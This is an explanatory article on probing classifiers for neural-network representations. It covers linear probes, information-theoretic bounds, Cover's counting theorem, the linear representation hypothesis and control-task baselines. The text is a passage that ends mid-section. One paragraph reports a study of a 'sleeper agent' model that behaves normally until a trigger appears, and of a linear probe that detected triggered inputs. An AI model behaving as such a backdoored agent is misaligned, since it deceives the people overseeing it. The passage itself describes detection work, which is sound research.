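# Probing classifiers and Gaussian-process probes: what they can and cannot show about model representations

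## What a probe is and the three claims it is used to support

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as the part of speech of a word, the truth of a sentence or the colour of an object in a picture. Researchers in language processing took up the method around 2015, when networks that learned from data were replacing systems with explicit grammatical parts and it was hard to tell what, if anything, these networks had learned about grammar. Engineers now also train probes to detect unwanted behaviour. A probe takes little compute to train, and its result fits in one number. It is less clear what researchers can conclude from that number, since a network can carry information that has no effect on its output.

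A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each layer turns the previous layer's list of numbers, called activations, into a new list. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has one list of activations for every token. The list for a given input at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. Many papers call it the network's representation of the input, though that term can suggest more than has been established. In Llama-3-8B, an open language model that Meta released in 2024, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Few of them mean anything on their own, so we can learn little by inspecting them by eye.

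### Building a probe

The researcher freezes the model's weights and runs a set of inputs through it. For each input, the researcher saves the hidden state at one chosen layer and pairs it with a label from human annotators or another outside source. The probe receives only these pairs, not the inputs themselves. The researcher holds out some of the pairs for testing.

Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing with two functions. The original model, f, is trained on one dataset to map an input x to an output y, and its hidden state at layer l is f_l(x). The probe, g, is trained on another dataset to map f_l(x) to a property z. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on the probe, the model and both datasets, but papers tend to report it as a fact about the model alone.

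The usual choice for g, when the property has two values, is logistic regression:

p(z = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Training means choosing w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the labelled examples,

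−Σ [ z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p) ],

which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels and grows steeply when it is confident and wrong. Because the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, this is a linear probe. In geometric terms it looks for a flat boundary, w · h + b = 0, with the positive examples on one side and the negative ones on the other. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, the probe computes one score per value and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

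Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that training a logistic regression probe is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. They also warn about overfitting. With thousands of activations and few examples, a probe can fit labels that have nothing to do with the hidden states, so only its score on held-out inputs is informative.

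### From true and false statements to a score

Suppose the property is truth. The researcher collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru", runs each through the model and saves the hidden state at the last token. For simplicity, suppose each hidden state has only three numbers. Training the probe gives weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and a constant b = −1, and a new statement has the hidden state h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5). The score is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.25 − 1 = 2.05, and σ(2.05) is about 0.89. The probe therefore assigns the statement an 89% probability of being true and, with a cut-off of 50%, classifies it as true. Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe classifies correctly.

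Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler did this with real models in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the study's linear classifier labelled 94% of test statements correctly, using hidden states from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B after some preprocessing and projection. Middle layers gave the best results. In later layers, the information was either gone or no longer linearly separable. A score of 94% is high if half the test statements are true, since blind guessing would get 50%. It would be unimpressive if 90% were true, since a classifier that always answered "true" would score 90%.

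Accuracy also depends on the cut-off. Suppose a probe scores three true statements 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the cut-off at 0.5, the probe gets four of six right. Lowering the cut-off to 0.35 gives five of six, with no change in the probe. A common alternative is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

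Neither measure shows why a probe is uncertain about a particular input. A commuter about to take a bus line for the first time might put the chance of a delay at 50% because they know nothing about the line. A neighbour who has ridden it daily for ten years might also say 50%, because it has been late on half of those days. The commuter's uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from too little evidence and shrinks with every ride. The neighbour's uncertainty is aleatory, and more rides will not remove it. Fuzzy labels also produce aleatory uncertainty, since more examples will not settle whether teal is blue or green. Logistic regression can return 0.5 in either situation. Gaussian process probes (GPP), which return a distribution over classifiers instead of one classifier, are meant to distinguish the two.

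### Where the method came from

The first studies that fit Belinkov's framework date from 2015 and used static word vectors. These assign each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context, so they are not hidden states in the sense used here. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on such vectors in seven languages to predict part of speech, gender, case, number and tense. Köhn compared each score with a floor, the accuracy of always answering with the most common class, and an approximate ceiling, the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent class. The ceiling is needed because a word like "put" has the same static vector in the present and past tense. With skip-gram, a popular type of word vector, the classifier got 94.4% of parts of speech right. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested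 for specific facts, such as the number of people who live in Italy, and found that a standard regression model could recover them from word vectors to a reasonable degree.

The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, they trained a separate linear probe at each of several layers to identify the object in the picture. The error fell almost without interruption, from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last.

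In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to investigate how a network computes its answers. They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one word at a time, to solve spelled-out sums with brackets, and then studied the best one. A network could work out each bracket separately and combine the results later, or it could keep a running total. These methods produce different intermediate values. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the first method should hold −1, the value inside the current bracket, and the second should hold 6. Linear probes predicted the running total far better, with a correlation between predicted and expected values of 0.95 on sums with nine numbers, compared with 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket method. Hupkes and colleagues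 concluded that the network follows something close to the running-total method, although the fit was poor for sums whose brackets nest to the right.

### Present, extractable, used

That conclusion is about how the network works and goes well beyond Köhn's finding that word vectors cluster by part of speech. Researchers have used probe scores to support three claims: that the information is present in the hidden state, that a simple probe can extract it, and that the model uses it.

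Presence is the weakest of the three claims. It requires only that hidden states differ systematically when the property differs, a dependence that information theory measures as mutual information. A probe of any complexity that beats a sensible baseline on held-out inputs is evidence for presence. A failed probe is weak evidence against it, because the probe may have been too simple or its training set too small. Presence is also easy to satisfy, because the input itself usually contains all the information a probe needs. Later layers can't add information about the input, since each computes its output from what the earlier layers pass on.

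Alain and Bengio use a photograph of a lion to illustrate the difference between information being present and being extractable. A printout of the photograph's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture lets a person recognise the lion in time to run. Similarly, their ResNet-50 probes improved from layer to layer even though information about the image cannot increase, so the rising score reflects how easily the object's identity can be extracted. Evidence for extractability therefore comes from probes of limited power, together with comparisons, such as control tasks with random labels, that show how much of the score is due to the probe itself.

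The claim that a model uses information is causal. It means that changing the information in the hidden state would change the output. The probing procedure doesn't test this, because the researcher saves the hidden states, trains the probe on them and never looks at the model's output again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions one way a probe can find information the model doesn't use, which is that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

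Early papers moved between these claims with little warning, as the examples in Belinkov's footnotes show. Conneau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if their classifier succeeds, the network is "storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates". Adi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a property which no classifier can predict is "not encoded in the representation", then corrected this in a parenthesis to "not encoded in a useful way", given how later processing would probably use it. Their sentence starts with a claim about presence, changes it to one about extractability, and ends close to a claim about use. Hupkes and colleagues took high accuracy as a sign that the information "is indeed computed by the network", on the premise that if a network computes something, it should be possible to extract it. That premise is plausible, but it does not support the reverse inference,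 from extraction to computation.

They did have a reason for trusting linear probes in particular. Their network's output layer applies a linear function to the hidden state, as a linear probe does. They warned that a more complex probe, which they thought the network's gates would require, might find features "not actually used by the network". The argument makes it more likely that the network uses the features a linear probe finds, but doesn't establish it, because the output layer and the probe can both be linear and still weight the activations quite differently.

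The practice continues despite the criticism. Keller and Eisenmann conclude from the truth probe on Llama-3-8B that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" in its early to middle layers, and that later layers produce wrong answers despite this. The probe's 94% score shows that a linear classifier can separate the hidden states of true and false test statements. It does not show whether anything downstream depends on that difference, or whether the difference is truth or something that accompanied truth in the dataset.

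### The same argument about brain scans

Neuroscientists had this dispute too, over a method called multivariate pattern analysis. In a typical experiment, volunteers lie in a scanner and look at, for example, striped patterns of two orientations. The scanner records activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, and a classifier, usually linear, learns to tell from the voxels which pattern a person was seeing. This is the same method as probing, applied to brain activity instead of a model's activations. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that an inference often drawn from such results is false. The inference, which they call "the decoder's dictum", is that if information can be decoded from neural activity, that is strong evidence about what the activity represents.

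Ritchie and colleagues' best example is visual motion. In a 2009 experiment they cite, a classifier reached 86% accuracy on the primary visual cortex, V1, and 65% on the area known as V5/MT+, even though most cells in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion and fewer than half of those in V1 are sensitive to motion at all. A likely reason is a bias in how V1 responds to different directions, which shows up in the scanner signal but has little to do with how the brain encodes motion. A classifier can also fail when the information is present. In macaques, a classifier could not distinguish individual faces using scans of certain face-selective regions, although recordings from single cells there showed that face identity is strongly represented.

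Defenders of the dictum reply that a linear classifier is a fair stand-in for the brain, because a neuron also adds up weighted inputs. Hupkes and colleagues reason similarly about their output layer. Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy" because they exploit whatever difference separates the two conditions, which need not be the difference the brain exploits. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* illustrates this with a simulation that decodes the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The decoding works because one form maps systematically onto the other, even though they are different codes. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, raise four conceptual challenges to the same inference.

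Part of this problem disappears with artificial networks, because a researcher can read every activation in a language model exactly, whereas a voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A classifier can still exploit any information that predicts the label, whether or not the model uses it. Evidence about use comes from interventions that a scanner does not allow, in which the researcher changes a hidden state while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. Early results were mixed. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust hidden states and improved a language model's handling of subject-verb agreement, while Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from the hidden states and found that a high probe score for a property did not guarantee that removing it would greatly reduce the model's performance.

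For some purposes, it is enough to show that information is present in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a linear detector from a handful of contrasting prompts, such as yes and no answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous, and it identified triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a detector has to be accurate, but the model doesn't have to use the direction the detector reads. Barez and colleagues accept this use of probes but consider it inappropriate to judge a model's safety from probe scores.

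## What probe accuracy measures in theory

The claim that a hidden state contains information depends on how information is defined, and probing researchers have mostly used the definition from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory. Under that definition, the presence of information in a hidden state shows very little about the network, and several researchers have proposed other quantities that better match what probes find.

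### Mutual information and the probe's bound

Let X be the input, R the hidden state and Z the property, such as whether a statement is true. The entropy of Z measures how uncertain we are about the label before seeing anything else:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The sum runs over the possible labels and the unit is the bit. A label that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is positive 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because we can usually guess it. The conditional entropy H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the hidden state. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

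I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

It is zero if the hidden state and the label are independent, and equals H(Z) if the hidden state settles the label completely.

Nobody can compute H(Z | R) directly, since it depends on the true probability p(z | r) of each label given each hidden state. A probe supplies an approximation, q(z | r). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the probe's expected cross-entropy into two parts:

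cross-entropy = H(Z | R) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true remaining uncertainty, which gives a lower bound:

I(Z; R) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

English parts of speech have an estimated entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits on test data, so BERT's hidden states contain an estimated minimum of 3.38 bits of information about part of speech.

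Accuracy leads to a similar bound. Suppose half the test statements for the truth probe on Llama-3-8B were true, and the probe was right 94% of the time and gave each answer 94% probability. Its cross-entropy would be 0.33 bits, so the hidden states would hold at least 0.67 of the 1 bit available. A probe with the same accuracy but 99.9% confidence in every answer would have a higher cross-entropy and therefore give a weaker lower bound.

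### Why presence is a nearly empty claim

The data processing inequality limits what any computation can do to mutual information. For every function f,

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X)

A hidden state f(X) cannot hold more information about a property than the input X does, because anyone who has X can compute f(X).

Pimentel and colleagues then applied the inequality in the other direction, from the hidden states back to the sentence. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many lists of real numbers, so two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same hidden states (ignoring rounding in the computer). If they never do, we could in principle recover the sentence from its hidden states, so the hidden states must contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. This is true of parts of speech, truth, and anything else a researcher might probe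 for.

The proof doesn't require the network to have learned anything. A network with random weights passes the same test if it gives different inputs different representations. So does a scheme that gives every sentence a unique serial number, an example from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). A perfect probe would therefore measure how far English sentences determine their parts of speech, which is a fact about English, not BERT. The presence of information reveals something about the network only if the network could have lost that information or never received it, as when a left-to-right model has not yet read the relevant word.

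### The case for the strongest probe

Since the bound implies that every probe underestimates the mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Others, including Alain and Bengio, had recommended simple probes. Pimentel and colleagues also rejected the choice Hewitt and Liang posed in 2019, between an accurate probe showing that a representation encodes linguistic structure and the probe having "just learned the task". They argued that a probe can only learn the task by using information in the hidden states.

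They applied their own advice in eleven languages, training 50 neural networks of varying size for each estimate and keeping the one that did best on validation data. They compared BERT's hidden states with fastText, a type of static word vector. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its hidden states determine which word is at each position. For parts of speech, however, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. For dependency labels, which describe the grammatical relation between two words, the estimate for BERT was higher in every language, but by at most 12%.

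The true gain cannot be negative, so a negative estimate must come from probes that failed to find information that was present. This is a problem for the argument for strong probes. Even the best of 50 networks gave a bound that was loose by an unknown amount, and the measured differences between representations partly reflected how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this and urged researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, since a network with one hidden layer can represent very complicated functions if that layer is wide enough.

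Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem but conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information does not account for the computation needed to recover the topic from the document. People want a representation in which some of that computation has already been done.

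### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build that limit into the definition. They first fix a predictive family V, the set of prediction rules that an observer may use, such as all linear probes. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of the family can approach:

H_V(Z | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[r](z)]

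H_V(Z) is the same minimum for rules that do not see the hidden state. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | R)

The family V must include functions that ignore the hidden state, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, but it can be much lower if V is smaller.

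In practice, a researcher still calculates the label's entropy minus the probe's cross-entropy on held-out data. For a linear probe, this difference directly estimates the information that linear probes can use. It is also a lower bound on mutual information, but possibly a very loose one. For probe families of limited complexity, the bound on the estimate's error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so quadrupling the examples halves it. Mutual information, by contrast, is hard to estimate when the data have thousands of dimensions.

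Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. If V is a set of ordinary text classifiers, encrypted messages contain almost no usable information about their topic, and decrypting them increases it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict Shannon, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. In these terms, the rising scores in Alain and Bengio's image network show that the information usable by a linear probe grows from layer to layer.

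The drawback is that the amount of usable information depends on the observer. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses the framework, describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". In a probing study, the observer is the probe. The model's later layers are a different observer, and a property can be easy for one to extract and hard for the other. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, which a researcher has to justify on other grounds.

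### A property that no linear probe can read

The exclusive-or problem shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose that each hidden state is a pair of numbers, and that the states form four equally large, tight clusters around (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The label is positive if the product of the two numbers is positive, so the first two clusters are positive and the last two are negative. The hidden state determines the label, and the mutual information between them is 1 bit.

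A linear probe gives a hidden state the score w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b. The scores are b ± (w₁ + w₂) at the centres of the positive clusters and b ± (w₁ − w₂) at the centres of the negative clusters, so both classes have an average score of b whatever the weights. Because the cross-entropy loss is convex, the probe minimises it by setting all three parameters to zero, which assigns every input a probability of 0.5. Its cross-entropy is then 1 bit, and the linear usable information is zero.

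Accuracy can hide this failure, because a line that cuts off one positive corner still classifies three of the four clusters correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. But if the clusters are symmetric, every linear probe with non-zero weights has an AUROC of 0.5, because the positive and negative scores are both distributed symmetrically around b.

A nonlinear probe with only two hidden units can solve the problem by computing the score |h₁ + h₂| − 1, which is 1 at both positive centres and −1 at both negative ones. A linear probe can also classify every case correctly if the model's next layer adds the product h₁h₂ as a third number. Linear usable information then rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit.

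### Allowing for a baseline and for limited data

Researchers often subtract the score of a simple baseline, such as static word vectors, from the score of the hidden states. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can mislead. Suppose the word alone determines the part of speech nine times out of ten, and a hidden state holds only the answers for the remaining tenth. The hidden state would score far below the baseline even though it contains the information the baseline lacks.

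Conditional probing gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe receives B joined to the hidden state and the other receives B joined to a list of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates

I_V(R → Z | B) = H_V(Z | B) − H_V(Z | B, R)

Conditional probing changed the results for two language models, ELMo (2018) and RoBERTa (2019). With plain subtraction, ELMo's first contextual layer held 0.20 bits more about part of speech than the word vectors did, and its second layer held 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss in the second layer was information the word itself already gives. In RoBERTa, too, information from context lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For named entities and sentiment, the trends across layers were the same with both methods. A linear probe on the joined lists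 still misses anything that depends on an interaction between them. If B held h₁ from the exclusive-or example and R held h₂, conditional probing with linear probes would find nothing.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead of the type of probe. They imagine a learner that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible prediction rules, and updates it on a dataset d_N of N examples. Bayesian mutual information is how much the hidden state then helps this learner:

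I_θ(R → Z | d_N) = H_θ(Z | d_N) − H_θ(Z | R, d_N)

Each term is a cross-entropy, the average surprisal under the learner's predictions of labels drawn from the true distribution. Given suitable priors, the quantity is zero with no data. As N grows, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner's prior includes the true distribution, and usable information if it does not. When information is easy to extract, the quantity rises after few examples.

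This quantity can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner assigns a probability of 2/3 to a match. The learner's average surprisal about the second coin is 1 bit without seeing the first and about 1.085 bits after seeing it, so the quantity is about −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect with real models. They trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole annotated corpus, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For English dependency labels, the hidden states of BERT and two of its relatives gave negative values when data were scarce, while fastText vectors gave positive ones. With the full English corpus, ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, made the most information available. However, their neural probes were only approximately Bayesian, because they used the single most probable set of weights instead of averaging over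 all plausible ones. This tends to make predictions overconfident when there are few examples, so it may account for some of the negative values.

### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe is simple in form, but with thousands of weights it can fit almost anything. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives a formula for how many ways of labelling a set of points a flat boundary can separate. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. Of the 2ⁿ ways to give each point one of two labels, a linear probe with a constant can fit exactly

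2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n−1. The proof, which Orhan (2014) sets out in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new point, a slight shift puts the new point on either side, and one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can take only one label.

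For the four corners of a square, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two missing ones are exclusive-or and its reverse. With 2,000 examples and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama-3-8B, the sum includes every term up to C(1999, 1999) and equals 2¹⁹⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2²⁰⁰⁰, which is every possible labelling. A linear probe can therefore score 100% on its training examples even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

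The probe can fit every labelling of up to 4,097 examples. At 8,194 examples it can fit half of them, in line with Cover's rule of two examples per adjustable weight. The share drops sharply around that point, from nearly all labellings at 7,500 examples to almost none at 9,000.

Perfect training accuracy also doesn't determine how a probe will classify the next example. With 2,001 points every labelling still fits, so for any new hidden state in general position, one perfect probe classifies it as positive and another as negative. Success on held-out inputs must therefore depend on factors other than the number of labellings a probe can fit. Cover names two: points cluster by category, and training methods tend to put the boundary midway between the categories.

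Bunched hidden states can also make probe accuracy misleading. Suppose each of 2,000 words has its own tight cluster of hidden states, with the centres in general position. A linear probe can then learn any labelling of the words, even a random one, and apply it correctly to new sentences that contain the same words. Held-out accuracy would be high even for labels the researcher made up, so researchers compare probes with control tasks and report selectivity.

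### Why linear probes work so often

Even so, linear probes predict many meaningful properties on inputs that differ from their training data. A popular explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2 new papers used the term in 2022 and 447 did in 2025.

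Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that often go under this name. Linear representation means that a hidden state is a weighted sum of feature directions,

r = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the input and aᵢ is its direction. Linear accessibility means that for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ · r is close to zᵢ. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ need not be the same. Suppose that a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly, because its product with the "cat" direction is 1 and with the "happy" direction 0. A probe's weights therefore need not point in the direction along which the model stores the feature.

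Linear accessibility is also a more demanding claim than linear representation, because a layer could represent features linearly even though no linear probe recovers them accurately. A layer can store many more features than it has dimensions if only a few are active in any one input. When at most k of m features are active, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from roughly k log(m/k) dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need nearly k² log(m/k), and that about k² log m is enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the dimensions a nonlinear decoder needs and roughly quadruples the number linear probes need.

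Linear structure may come from the way networks are built. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, note that transformers move information between positions through linear maps and use another linear map to turn the last hidden state into word scores. They prove that any feature a network communicates through such a map must lie in a subspace that does not depend on context. Their definition of such a feature already requires that a linear function can recover it, so the proof assumes much of what it explains.

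Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%. With some random initializations, the model still arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in those runs. A linear output layer seems to make linear structure more likely, but that structure can also arise without one.

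Other explanations are less complete. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that normalisation, which repeatedly rescales hidden states, may favour features stored as directions over features stored as lengths. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, models with the same output distribution either all have a given linear property or all lack it. Lee and colleagues point out that two often-cited 2024 proofs, one by Park and colleagues and one by Jiang and colleagues, apply only to the last layer. The proofs therefore do not cover the middle layers, where many probes, including the truth probe on Llama-3-8B, work best.

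### Features that are not single directions

The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features are linear directions, and a weak form, in which some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak form is hard to refute because a single linear feature satisfies it. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim must specify the model, layer, feature and dataset.

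Their survey lists several counterexamples to the strong form. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. Several models, including Llama-3-8B, place the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. Recurrent networks have stored a token's position in concentric layers.

A linear probe may still succeed on such features, depending on which classes it has to separate. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one day, or any run of neighbouring days, from the rest, but no line in the plane of the circle can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. For concentric layers, no flat boundary can separate an inner layer from one that surrounds it.

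A probe's accuracy can also depend on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying discs as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of two facts: whether it belongs to the current player and which colour that player has. A linear probe may therefore fail to recover the colour even if the model represents both facts as directions.

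## Baselines that separate the probe from the representation

A probe with thousands of weights can fit labels that mean nothing, so 97% accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers compare it with baselines that remove the hidden state, the word's context, the model's training or the meaning of the labels. Each baseline tests a different explanation for the probe's success.

### Simple baselines and random weights

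The simplest baseline is a classifier that ignores the hidden state and always predicts the most common label. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) used it with GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million weights. The baseline scored 12.6% on parts of speech and 78.3% on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. A logistic regression probe scored 89.6% and 81.2%. The probe therefore beat the baseline by 77 points on parts of speech but by only about 3 on coreference, even though its scores on the two tasks were similar.

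A stronger baseline uses the word but not its context. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) gave each word the tag it had most often in the training data. This baseline got 89.9% of part-of-speech tags right, and probes on static word vectors did about equally well. The best networks reached about 97%, so context accounts for only about seven points. Context matters more for supertags, a set of 1,327 categories that specify how a word combines with its neighbours. On these, the baseline scored 71.6% and the best network 93.1%.

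In their main comparison, Zhang and Bowman compared recurrent networks trained on translation, language modelling and two other tasks with a network of the same kind that had random, untrained weights. The probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The table shows their part-of-speech accuracy when trained on all the labelled sentences, a tenth of them, or a hundredth.

| | All data | 10% | 1% |
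|---|---|---|---|
| Trained language model | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Random weights | 93.8% | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Most frequent tag of each word | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three points of the trained one and beat networks trained to reproduce their input. With 1% of the data, it fell below the baseline that ignores context.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network's hidden states retain some information about neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough examples memorises which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words. The untrained network did better than every trained one, so the trained networks' advantage in tagging cannot come from retaining more information about the neighbouring words.

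A random-weight baseline shows how much of a score comes from training rather than from the input, the architecture and the probe. It is a demanding baseline because a random network usually loses no information about the sentence, as Pimentel and colleagues' theorem implies.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and replaced the labels. They assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, drawn at random with the same frequencies as the real tags. Each word kept its tag in every context, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Because grammar doesn't help predict these labels, the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag.

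If every occurrence of a word had been given a new random tag, no probe could have beaten chance on held-out sentences, and the comparison would have been useless. With one tag per word, a probe can get at most the share of test words that also occur in the training data right, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

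| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large multilayer probe can memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 0.1-point advantage over the linear probe is weak evidence of nonlinear structure in ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training, was then the usual way to limit probe complexity, but it did not improve selectivity on this task.

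The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although it is part of a singular name. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this probe combined the word's plural ending with its status as a name to form a category that ELMo itself may not represent.

Selectivity favours the simpler probe less clearly in a second task, where the probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control version assigned each word one of three rules at random: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words without a hidden layer, got 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task but 93.0% on the control task. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the probes for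 selectivity, the most accurate one had hidden layers, so a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

Control tasks can also change the comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first). A probe on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3%, close to the second layer's accuracy, but its selectivity was only 20.6. On accuracy alone, the second layer seems barely better than random weights. Hewitt and Liang argue that probes on the untrained network rely on word identity, which is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe there has to use something else.

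### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different comparison called a control function. It keeps the real labels and degrades the hidden state R, for example by replacing it with a static vector for the same word, c(R). The gain is

I(Z; R) − I(Z; c(R))

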